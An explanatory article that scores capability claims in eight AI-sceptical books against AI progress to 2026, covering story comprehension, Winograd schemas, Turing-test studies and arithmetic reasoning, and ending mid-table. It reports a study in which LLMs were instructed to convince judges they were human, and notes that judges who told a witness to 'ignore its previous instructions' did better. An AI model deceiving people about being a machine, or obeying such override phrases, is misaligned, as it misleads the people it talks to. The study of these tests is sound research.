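# Capability claims in AI-sceptical books, scored against AI progress from 2023 to 2026

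## The books and how their claims are scored

Eight books for general readers, published between September 2019 and May 2025, argue that artificial intelligence (AI) can do less than the companies selling it say. Their authors include computer scientists, economists, a cognitive scientist, a philosopher, a linguist and a sociologist. Many of their statements are capability claims, meaning statements about what AI systems can or cannot do, or will or will not come to do, that are precise enough to check. AI changed a great deal while the books were being written and even more afterwards. In December 2026, a reader of any of them will find some passages that still hold and others about software that few people remember.

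### Eight books

The earliest of the books is *Rebooting AI* (2019), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, found statistical patterns without understanding what they were about. According to InfoQ's summary, they proposed giving programs a large body of knowledge about the world in symbolic form, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can reason with.

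A month later Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She wrote that "today's AI is far from general intelligence" and saw no sign of machines acquiring common sense. She believed that people overestimate AI because they underestimate how complex their own minds are.

In 2021 Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, published *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, which disputes the belief that human-level AI is only a matter of time. According to The New Atlantis' review, *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, Larson bases his argument on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction works out what given rules entail. Induction generalises from data, and machine learning is induction. Abduction infers an explanation that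 neither the rules nor the data supply, as when Edgar Allan Poe's detective concludes from some hair, a razor and a strange voice that an orangutan committed the murders. Larson holds that people make such inferences constantly, even in following a conversation, and that nobody knows how to program them.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, went much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Their target was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. "An AGI is impossible," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). They reason that a computer can only run what mathematics can model, and that mathematics cannot fully model a complex system such as a human being.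 They liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The second edition (2025) makes the same core argument.

*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, has the least to do with what AI can do. According to MIT Sloan (2023), they ask who benefits from new technology. Writing for the Institute for the Future of Work, Acemoglu asked for a focus on "machine usefulness rather than machine intelligence". The book's checkable claim, that better machines do not by themselves make most people better off, is about the effects of technology.

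Marcus wrote *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) alone. The book is mainly about regulation, but in it he also said that the technology behind chatbots was unpredictable and always would be, and made several forecasts about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

In the same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI Snake Oil*. They distinguish generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, from predictive AI, by which they mean systems that forecast what will happen to individual people so that institutions can make decisions about them, such as whom to hire. In the excerpt in Spike's *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (2024), they call generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable", though they find the products immature and unreliable. Predictive AI, they write, "not only does not work today but will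 likely never work".

The latest of the eight books is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They treat "AI" as a marketing term for unrelated kinds of automation, and they see chatbots as machines that produce plausible text with no mind behind it.

AI sceptics disagree with one another, most plainly over whether chatbots are any use. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a new preface for the 2025 paperback, and *AI_SNAKE_OIL* (2026), a reader's notes on the book, quotes from the preface: "We are heavy users of generative AI ourselves, especially for computer programming". They add that they can hardly imagine going back to writing code without it. Bender and Hanna also accept that some machine learning is useful as an everyday tool, but their examples are spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists where to look hardest on a scan. Marcus's view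 falls between these two. In a passage that Skeptic (2024) quotes, he wrote that a computer as reliable as the one in *Star Trek* could change the world, but that the present technology is "a mess, seductive but unreliable".

They also disagree about the distant future. If someone built a machine with human-level common sense by joining a neural network to a store of explicit knowledge, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong. Marcus and Davis could fairly say that they had recommended that approach. Larson, who treats human-level AI as an open scientific question, would have his answer. Readers can therefore infer very little about one of these authors from a verdict on another.

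### LLMs, reasoning models and agents

Most of the claims from 2021 onwards are about large language models (LLMs) or apply to them. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, using examples and ratings from people, to produce a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

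A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers give it problems and let it write out its working at length. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to favour working that ended in a correct answer. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. An agent can run a program it has just written, read the error message and try again, whereas the ChatGPT of 2022 could write code but not run it.

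Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. In December 2026 these are reasoning models, and for serious work people run them as agents, singly or in large teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or longer. None of the twelve authors could test anything like that when they wrote their first editions. How far each author was from having such models depends on when they stopped writing, which can be well before publication.

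| Book | Published | Latest date of the writing | Newest text systems by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rebooting AI* | September 2019 | January 2019 | Voice assistants, translation programs, question-answering tools |
| *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* | October 2019 | 2019 | GPT-2 at the latest |
| *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* | 2021 | Early 2021 | GPT-3 |
| *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* | August 2022; second edition 2025 | 2022; 2025 | GPT-3; for the second edition, ChatGPT and its successors |
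| *Power and Progress* | May 2023 | Early 2023 | ChatGPT, only months old |
| *Taming Silicon Valley* | September 2024 | 2024 | GPT-4 |
| *AI Snake Oil* | September 2024; paperback September 2025 | 2024; preface and epilogue 2025 | GPT-4; for the new parts, early reasoning models and agents |
| *The AI Con* | May 2025 | Late 2024 | GPT-4 and its rivals; o1 just out |

Some of these dates take some research to establish. Marcus and Davis state on their website that they finalised their text in January 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the first LLM to get much public attention, a month later, so *Rebooting AI* was written before LLMs were widely known. Bender and Hanna write in their preface that they are "writing now, in late 2024", when reasoning models were a few months old. Parts of *AI Snake Oil* may be older than its publication date suggests, since VentureBeat reported during the first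 generative AI craze that its authors were about to hand in a draft. Publicity copy is a poor guide to dates. The text that The Portobello Bookshop carries for Landgrebe and Smith's second edition puts the first edition in the same week as ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, but the University at Buffalo had announced the book on 22 August.

### Four kinds of claim

Some claims describe current systems, so they are true or false only of a particular program in a particular month. For instance, Marcus reported that ChatGPT had produced the statement "1kg of bricks and 2kg of feathers weigh the same", an example that Publishers Weekly repeats in its review of *Taming Silicon Valley*.

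Descriptions of AI systems go out of date quickly, as Marcus and Davis found when they repeated many of their book's experiments in August 2019, a month before it was published. Amazon's image-recognition service had improved markedly on one detail from a photograph of Julia Child's kitchen, which it now labelled "Chair" with 99.9 per cent confidence. It labelled another detail "Food". Google's Talk to Books, a tool that answered questions with passages from books, had become better at naming the magical objects in *Harry Potter* but worse at identifying who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver. Six of its passages had pointed to Judas in April 2018, but only three did in August 2019.

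None of this made Marcus and Davis wrong about January. They were describing AI at the time, not predicting how it would change, so their description should not be scored as a failed forecast just because it is out of date. But sceptical writers usually present such errors as evidence of a deeper problem. If an error later disappears with more of the same approach, the description is still accurate for its time, but the explanation is in doubt.

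The diagnosis is usually that one method is limited. Larson wrote, in a passage quoted in Conversational Leadership's *Why Computers Can’t Think the Way We Do*, that the inferences behind general intelligence "cannot be programmed, learned, or engineered with our current knowledge of AI". Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *AI Snake Oil*, they argue that nobody can prevent generative AI from producing false statements, because it imitates patterns in text and does not memorise facts.

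A claim that a method cannot do something is hard to score when it is unclear whether a later success used that method. A reasoning model is still an LLM, but an agent that passes its sums to a calculator combines an LLM with another component, which may be exactly what the critic had asked for. Marcus and Davis wanted systems that combine learning with explicit symbols, so a success that depended on a symbolic tool cannot count wholly against them. It does not count wholly for them either if the model did the hard part and the tool only checked the arithmetic. Scoring such a success therefore requires finding out what each component contributed.

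Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is one of impossibility in principle, for every method and for all time. A single success would refute it, but no number of failures could establish it without a proof, since the next attempt might work. The University at Buffalo's announcement mixes a dated claim with an undated one. Elon Musk had said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and the university replied, "not by 2025, not ever!" The first part could be scored at the end of 2025, but "not ever" has no deadline. Landgrebe and Smith also claim that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow, which is more useful for scoring because crows can be tested.

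Narayanan and Kapoor's "will likely never work" is a weaker claim of the same kind, because "likely" allows that it might work. They say the obstacle is that people are unpredictable, which better machines would not change.

Most readers who ask whether the sceptics were right are thinking of forecasts of timing or effect. Marcus made several in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), an excerpt printed in *Fortune*. "GPT-5 will either be significantly delayed or not meet expectations," he wrote. In the same sentence he predicted that companies would struggle to put GPT-4 and GPT-5 into extensive daily use, that competition would grow, that margins would be thin, and that OpenAI's profits would not justify its valuation, then $86 billion. These are at least five forecasts, and some can come true while others fail. Some are also easier to check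 than others. Anyone can look up a profit margin, but a delay can only be judged against a promised date, and "expectations" could mean those of OpenAI's chief executive or the low ones Marcus held. Bets with agreed terms avoid most of these problems, and Marcus has made some. The programmer Dan Luu had to work with forecasts in ordinary prose when scoring Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry's finances.

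### The scoring rule

Start with the author's exact words. Then fix the date of writing, the system or class of systems that the author had in view, and the ability in question. Only after that look at what happened, and give one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: the claim held.
- Partly borne out: it held in part.
- Overtaken: later systems did what the author had ruled out.
- Open: the evidence is not in.
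- Unscorable: the wording is too vague to check.

Descriptions are scored against the AI systems that existed when they were written, so a description can be borne out even if it is now obsolete. "Overtaken" is used for claims about later systems, which include limits, impossibilities and forecasts.

Scoring starts with a claim's exact words because small changes in wording change what would refute it. In 2019 Narayanan posted slides online saying that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work", as quoted by VentureBeat. The book defines AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (2024), published in the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes it as applications that "do not (and perhaps cannot) work". A hiring program that did slightly better than chance would refute the claim in the slides,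 but not the one in the book if the vendor had advertised something better. The newsletter's version is even harder to refute because of the word "perhaps".

Some capability claims can't be scored because of their wording, whatever their philosophical merits. Bender and Hanna write that sellers of AI credit it with things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". If a program does one of those things well, they can reply that it did so without judgment, and no experiment will settle the matter.

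An example from *Rebooting AI* shows how the rule applies. The French sentence *Je mange un avocat pour le déjeuner* is about eating an avocado, but *avocat* also means lawyer. Marcus and Davis reported that Google Translate produced "I eat a lawyer for lunch" in January 2019. They got the same result on 2 August from both Google Translate and DeepL, which they considered the best public translation program of the time. The ability is choosing the right sense of a word using knowledge of what people normally eat. The claim is a description, and its verdict is "borne out" because the program did what they reported. LLMs now translate the sentence correctly, so the example is obsolete, but theSclaim was accurate when it was made. The verdict would be "overtaken" if Marcus and Davis had written that no system trained on text could ever tell the two meanings apart.

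They did make a larger claim nearby. In an extract that gotcha! reposted, they called robust machine reading "such a distant prospect", which is an undated forecast. It needs its own verdict, which can't be based on the lawyer example.

Two errors can distort the scoring, and each tends to suit one side. One is overstating a claim until it fails, which critics of the sceptics are tempted to do. Sympathetic readers can do it too. Mind Matters (2021), a site sympathetic to Larson, summarised the central message of one of his talks as the view that computers will never achieve artificial intelligence. In the book, Larson calls the possibility of human-level AI a "scientific unknown" and qualifies his statement about what cannot be engineered with the words "our current knowledge of AI". A breakthrough would refute the claim that computers will never achieve AI, but it would refute the book only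 if it came from methods that Larson had already dismissed.

The opposite error is to narrow a claim afterwards until it survives. Marcus observes in *Taming Silicon Valley* that companies often fix the errors that critics publish, but that "new errors along similar lines inevitably pop up". He may well be right, but a defender who decides afterwards what counts as similar will always find an example, so the kind of error has to be defined before anyone looks for new cases. A qualification is legitimate if the author published it before the result. Smith granted in 2022 that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", so he can cite that exemption when a program wins at chess, but he can't extend it to ordinary conversation after a program has learned to converse.

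## Understanding stories, common sense and conversation

### A lost pocketbook and a burnt hamburger

The language examples in the 2019 books are stories that a child could follow. Marcus and Davis used a passage from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy called Almanzo has found a pocketbook full of money and asks a Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Mr Thompson jumps, slaps his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. He snatches it back, counts the notes and says with relief that the boy didn't steal any. Marcus and Davis asked why Mr Thompson slapped his pocket, whether he knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke, and whether all the money was still there. People find these questions easy, but Marcus and Davis wrote that no AI system of the time could handle them.

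In Mitchell's story, a man orders a rare hamburger at a restaurant, and it arrives burnt to a crisp. When the waitress asks about it, he says it's great, then storms out without paying. Readers have to infer whether he ate the hamburger. They can do so because they know that someone who orders rare meat doesn't want it burnt, that "great" can be sarcastic, and that diners who enjoy their food usually pay for it. Mitchell thought that the programs of 2019 lacked this kind of knowledge, and she saw no sign that they would soon get it.

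Current LLMs answer all of these questions correctly and can explain their answers. This is weak evidence, because both books have been in print since 2019 and an LLM's training text may include the questions along with other people's answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) emphasise this problem in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They cite an experiment in which researchers hid incorrect options from multiple-choice tests and commercial models filled them in, which the models could hardly have done without having seen the tests. A fairer check uses unpublished text. People do this all the time when they paste in the morning's emails and ask an LLM what a colleague is annoyed about, and current models are good at it.

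Both books' claims are borne out as descriptions of 2019, but Marcus and Davis's forecast has been overtaken. They called robust machine reading "such a distant prospect", and GPT-4 could answer questions like theirs in March 2023, three and a half years after their book came out. LLMs still make mistakes about texts in front of them, and Marcus has since set harder tests with whole films and novels, so a defender could argue that their reading isn't yet "robust". The book's own example of what machines couldn't read, a page of *Farmer Boy*, weakens that defence.

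AI progress has overtaken Mitchell's doubt about common sense in everyday human affairs, so far as text can show it. The verdict on physical common sense is open. In *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science*, a review of Bender and Hanna's book, the physicist Suvrat Raju (2025) thinks LLMs have clearly acquired some understanding of the world, but notes that they have a limited grasp of physical dynamics that even animals understand intuitively.

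### The trophy and the suitcase

A single story makes a poor test, because a program may get it right by luck. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a more systematic test, the Winograd schema, named after the AI researcher Terry Winograd. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Larson later used these schemas in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* to argue that reading takes knowledge that statistics about words don't supply.

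Levesque expected the test to be very easy to mark and hard to game. Because the sentences are paired, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it should score about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. His rules also banned pairs that a program could solve from word associations. For example, "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" was not allowed, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

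For years, no program did well on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 competition with six entrants and 60 pronoun problems, which the organisers had taken mostly from books as a qualifying round for the true schemas. The best program scored 58 per cent. Most of the others relied on explicit knowledge, but only the knowledge that the published examples needed, and they did no better than chance on new ones. This counts slightly against Marcus and Davis, who proposed explicit knowledge as the remedy. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original collection did so in 2018, scoring 57.1 per cent.

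Then researchers tried large language models, trained first on ordinary text and then on sentences resembling the schemas. In May 2019 Kocijan's team reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences. In November another team reached 90.1 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for people.

Larson's book appeared in 2021, more than a year later. If he is claiming that learning from data can't solve Winograd schemas, the claim was already out of date when the book was published.

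Winning didn't prove that the systems had common sense, and Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and Davis, argue that they lacked it. Some of the test sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree falls through a roof in a storm, and "it" has to be either repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so a system can choose the right noun by word association. An earlier study had found 37 such sentences among the 273. The models had also trained on so much text that it probably included some of the answers. When other researchers corrected for these flaws and for lax marking, the scores dropped significantly. Models that picked the right noun also often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

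Some people had made this objection before anyone passed, so it wasn't just a reaction to the result. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who supervised Mitchell's doctorate, wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would look for "clever tricks" to solve this one narrow kind of sentence. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did.

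It is also consistent to treat failure as informative and success as inconclusive. A program that can't tell which object is too large for a suitcase lacks something that every adult has, but one that can tell may have found the answer another way. Still, after 2019 nobody could use the schemas to show that machines lack common sense. Larson's wider claim, that nobody knows how to engineer abduction, needs better evidence than pronoun tests, and AI's recent mathematical results bear on it more directly.

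### The argument that machines can't converse

Landgrebe and Smith's claim is much stronger, because it covers every machine that anyone could ever build. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, applied it to conversation, and the 2022 book has a chapter on why machines won't master language, which ends with a section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". In outline the argument runs:

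1. Human conversation is the product of a complex system, the human brain and body in their surroundings.
2. Nobody can make a mathematical model of a complex system that predicts its behaviour well enough to reproduce it.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can converse as people do.

They add that conversation is a necessary part of general intelligence, so that artificial general intelligence is impossible too.

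The opening premise is fairly safe. In this argument, a complex system is one whose parts change one another's behaviour, and which depends on its context, takes in energy from outside and has no fixed set of possible states. Brains and the weather both fit this definition.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) gives the everyday version: nobody knows whether it will rain next Saturday, and nobody can reliably beat the stock market. The formal version relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which these averages differ, so that the average over many players is almost useless for predicting what will happen to any one of them. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by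 either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a player who wins and loses equally often shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After ten wins and ten losses, $100 has become about $35.

They think machine learning runs into the same difficulty. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of past cases, but that guarantees low error on future cases only if those cases come from the same probability distribution. They argue that conversation doesn't meet this condition, because people coin words, change their aims halfway through a sentence and refer to things that happened an hour ago.

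It does fail, but that only removes a guarantee of success, and the argument depends on a proof of failure. A forecast for tomorrow is useful even though nobody can prove that tomorrow will resemble the past. Conversation also has a looser standard of success than forecasting. A weather model has to match the actual weather, whereas a conversation partner only has to say something apt. There are usually many apt things to say, so the partner doesn't need to predict what a particular person would have said.

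Landgrebe and Smith state as a premise in their 2022 book that engineers can match human intelligence only by creating a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. LLMs challenge this step of their argument most. LLM developers modelled text, which is one of the things brains produce, and made no attempt to model a brain, yet the resulting programs can converse.

Nobody disputes premise 3, but people disagree about what follows from it. Some critics reply that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that such a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure, so the critics' reply is not a good objection. A better objection starts from Landgrebe and Smith's concession that LLMs are computable "partial models" of a complex system. Whether a partial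 model is good enough for conversation is a question for experiment.

The 2019 paper also named three "insurmountable hurdles", and these are easier to check than the general argument:

- No known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue. One reason they give is that the next step in a conversation depends on more than the step just before it. That is true, but an LLM takes the whole conversation so far as its input, up to a generous limit.
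- Human dialogue varies so much that nobody could collect enough data to train a machine. In the event, developers trained on a large share of the public internet, and the models turned out to handle topics and phrasings that were not in it.
- A machine can't recover from the words alone what people leave unsaid. Mitchell's hamburger story consists almost entirely of what people leave unsaid.

In 2022 Landgrebe and Smith said that the impossibility they claimed was mainly mathematical. Turing proved an impossibility of this kind in the 1930s, when he showed that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. There is no comparable proof about conversation. William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) argues that their book shows only practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model of the mind may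 not be needed. By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were writing of the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", which sounds closer to practical impossibility than to the mathematical kind.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith set a usable standard for general intelligence in a conversation machine. It must handle an open-ended variety of topics without requiring the person to make special efforts because it is a machine. They judged that nothing built up to then, from the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to Siri and Alexa, came close, and for 2019 that was correct. They also said that machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue", which is a claim about the method's future.

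In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, the best-known test of machine conversation, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began with an easier version, in which each judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported that judges took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent, so GPT-4 was still some way behind people.

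A year later Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version. They recruited 126 psychology students and then, as a replication, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each judge had two conversations at once on a split screen, one with another participant and one with a machine, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games. All the LLMs had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 also had a persona, a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words.

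The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the machine from a person would pick it 50 per cent of the time.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
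| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 adopted a persona, judges picked it as the human over a real person nearly three times in four, and both groups of judges did so significantly more often than chance. ELIZA served as a check that the judges were not guessing, since random guesses would have given it a score of about 50 per cent.

How much this result shows depends on what the test measures. Jones and Bergen think it measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so the persona included instructions not to know too much. The judges were lay people with no reward for correctly identifying the human. Those who said something strange, or told the witness to ignore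 its previous instructions, did better than the rest. An expert with an hour and some money at stake would be harder to fool.

The persona prompt is a page of instructions in plain English. It contains no replies for the model to copy, and the model had to apply it to whatever a stranger typed. This weakens some readers' objection to the prompt, which is that people wrote it and the models did much worse without it.

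In 2019, before the result, Landgrebe and Smith said that passing the test as Turing described it was not a useful criterion for general intelligence, so they can fairly refuse to count the result as a sign of general intelligence. But they can't deny that it is evidence about conversation, because in the same passage they kept what they called Turing's core idea, that one can gauge intelligence by how well a machine mimics human dialogue.

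Landgrebe and Smith maintain their position in the second edition of their book, whose description says that the arguments "apply already to Large Language Models such as ChatGPT". The new edition adds material on practical intelligence, meaning unconscious skill on which they believe conscious thought depends. They say that no training data for it could ever exist. That may be a limit for robots, but it's harder to see why it should stop a program from holding a typed conversation, when several now do.

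Their 2026 paper concentrates on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores. Besides contamination, it complains of badly made questions and of developers tuning their models to the tests. Much of this is fair, and Landgrebe and Smith are careful to say that bad benchmarks don't prove their own thesis. But a live conversation with a stranger is largely immune to these complaints, because the judge makes up the questions on the spot. It is close to the kind of test they ask for themselves, with fresh material that was not available during training. They expect machines to fail such tests because, in their view, a model can't handle sequences of tokens that it never met in training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

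Taken literally, that prediction has already failed. Raju calculates that a modern LLM's vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens allows over 10³⁰ sequences of just six tokens, far more than all the sentences people have ever written. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but a paragraph or two of ordinary typing is enough to produce one that was in no model's training data. If LLMs couldn't handle new sequences, they would fail within the first minute of most conversations.

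The claim that machine learning can't be extended to human dialogue is overtaken for typed conversations as long as those Jones and Bergen tested. The larger claim, that no machine will ever master dialogue "in its full generality", is open. Full generality would include the conversations of a long friendship, quarrels, and speech with its tone and gestures, and five minutes of small talk is a tiny part of that. Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that the rest is mathematically impossible.

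### Stochastic parrots

Bender and Hanna could accept every number in that table and still argue that fluent text misleads people about its source. They call LLMs "text extruding machines" and "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that Bender co-wrote. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. As Raju explains the argument, a model trained only on text can learn the form of language, for example that "furry" often appears near "cat", but it can't learn what "cat" means because it never encounters one.

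This argument contains two claims that people on both sides tend to conflate. The first, which tests can settle, is that a machine that only strings word patterns together should perform badly when a task depends on what the words mean. The second is that the machine doesn't understand any of what it does, however well it performs.

Bender made a very strong version of the performance claim at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, according to a 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon. She said that when an LLM's output is correct, this is pure chance, and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. This is easy to check with Winograd schemas, because each has two possible answers. The best system of 2019 got about 246 out of 273 right, and the probability of doing that well by tossing a coin is less than one in 10⁴⁰. Even if contamination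 explains some of the correct answers, memorised answers are not correct by chance.

Perhaps she meant that nothing in the training is aimed at truth, so true sentences are accidental even when they are common. That is a reasonable description of training to predict text. It fits reasoning models less well, because their developers reward correct answers directly.

The Philosophical Salon's essay argues that the book contradicts itself, because Bender and Hanna say that LLMs don't work but also describe translators and illustrators losing commissions to generative AI. If the output were truly garbage, the essay argues, nobody would want it. This argument is too hasty, because a cheap, bad product can drive out a good one. Unwanted output can also do damage, as in the book's example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that had to suspend submissions because so many people were sending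 it stories written by ChatGPT. The book contradicts itself only if "doesn't work" means that the output is no better than noise, though Bender's comparison of LLMs to a Magic 8 Ball does imply that.

If the parrot claim is read as a limit on performance, models had already passed that limit before *The AI Con* came out. They still produce falsehoods, sometimes fluently and at length, but saying that models make errors is a much weaker criticism than saying that their output is random.

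The claim about understanding is harder to judge, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A program that stored a good reply to every possible remark would converse perfectly, but hardly anyone would say that it understood the conversation. No real program could be built that way, given Raju's arithmetic, but the example shows that a high score isn't enough to establish understanding, and that one also has to look at how the program gets its answers.

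Raju describes models trained only on the written records of board games. In the chess records, a move appears as a pair of squares, such as d2d4. The model learns to predict the next move without being shown a board or having a word for a pawn. When researchers probed a model trained on Othello, a simpler game played with black and white discs, they found an internal representation of the game, so training on form alone had produced something that tracked what the symbols were about.

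Othello has 64 squares and a short list of rules, so the Othello model is far from showing that an LLM understands grief or cats. But it does count against Bender's argument that a system trained only on symbols can never get beyond them. Bender and Hanna could reply that an internal map of a board isn't what they mean by understanding. Their stated aim is to dispel the idea that LLMs have "a semblance of human understanding", but they don't say what observation would count as a semblance, so the claim can't be scored as worded.

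Bender and Hanna also make a claim about people, which has held up better. They write that even when text doesn't come from a person, it is "difficult not to imagine some humanlike mind behind it". Jones and Bergen's judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine, yet most of those who met GPT-4.5 in its persona chose it as the human, which bears out the claim. ELIZA's share of the votes is a weaker example than it looks, because several judges chose it for seeming too unpleasant to be a computer ("I don't think AI would be so rude," one explained).

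## Reasoning and new discoveries

Marcus was complaining that neural networks reason badly long before any of them could hold a conversation. To show that AI could not reason, he pointed to ChatGPT's remark about bricks and feathers. In *An Excerpt from Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he wrote that generative models are "frequently wrong, and never in doubt". He went further in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann about the book, saying that generative AI doesn't work for "the type of formal reasoning you need in chess", or for everyday formal reasoning about the world.

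Marcus's explanation goes back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The network copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the network had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolation (handling cases that lie among their training examples) and bad at extrapolation (handling cases beyond them). He thinks LLMs have the same fault on a larger scale.

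Bender and Hanna's doubts are about science more than logic. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of their book, quotes at length their argument that AI's prestige may narrow research to questions the tools can handle, and that with systems trained on past data "the visible possibilities are narrow indeed". They also complain that AI's promoters see science as a matter of ideas "rather than communities of practice", a phrase that Walters (2025) quotes in *The ouroboros of hype*. The notes to their 2024 podcast episode, *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, give "Not likely" as the answer to whether AI will someday do all our scientific research for us. Bender and Hanna don't claim in these passages that AI can't discover anything, though many readers think they do, and the parrot metaphor encourages that reading.

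### Five small kiwis

A month after Marcus's book came out, six researchers at Apple published the kind of evidence he needed in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 different ways. A pupil who can work out one version should be able to work out the rest, but a model that has memorised the published problem may fail on the new versions.

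Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, and most did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. This first result is weak. The score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading standard model, hardly changed, and other researchers objected that the team had used the wrong statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede that the drop is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

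Their second experiment is much harder to dismiss. They added to each problem a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem asked for the total of a shopping bill at current prices and mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year. The larger o1-preview applied the discount and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

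The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The middle column is for problems with two extra clauses that did matter.

| Model | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
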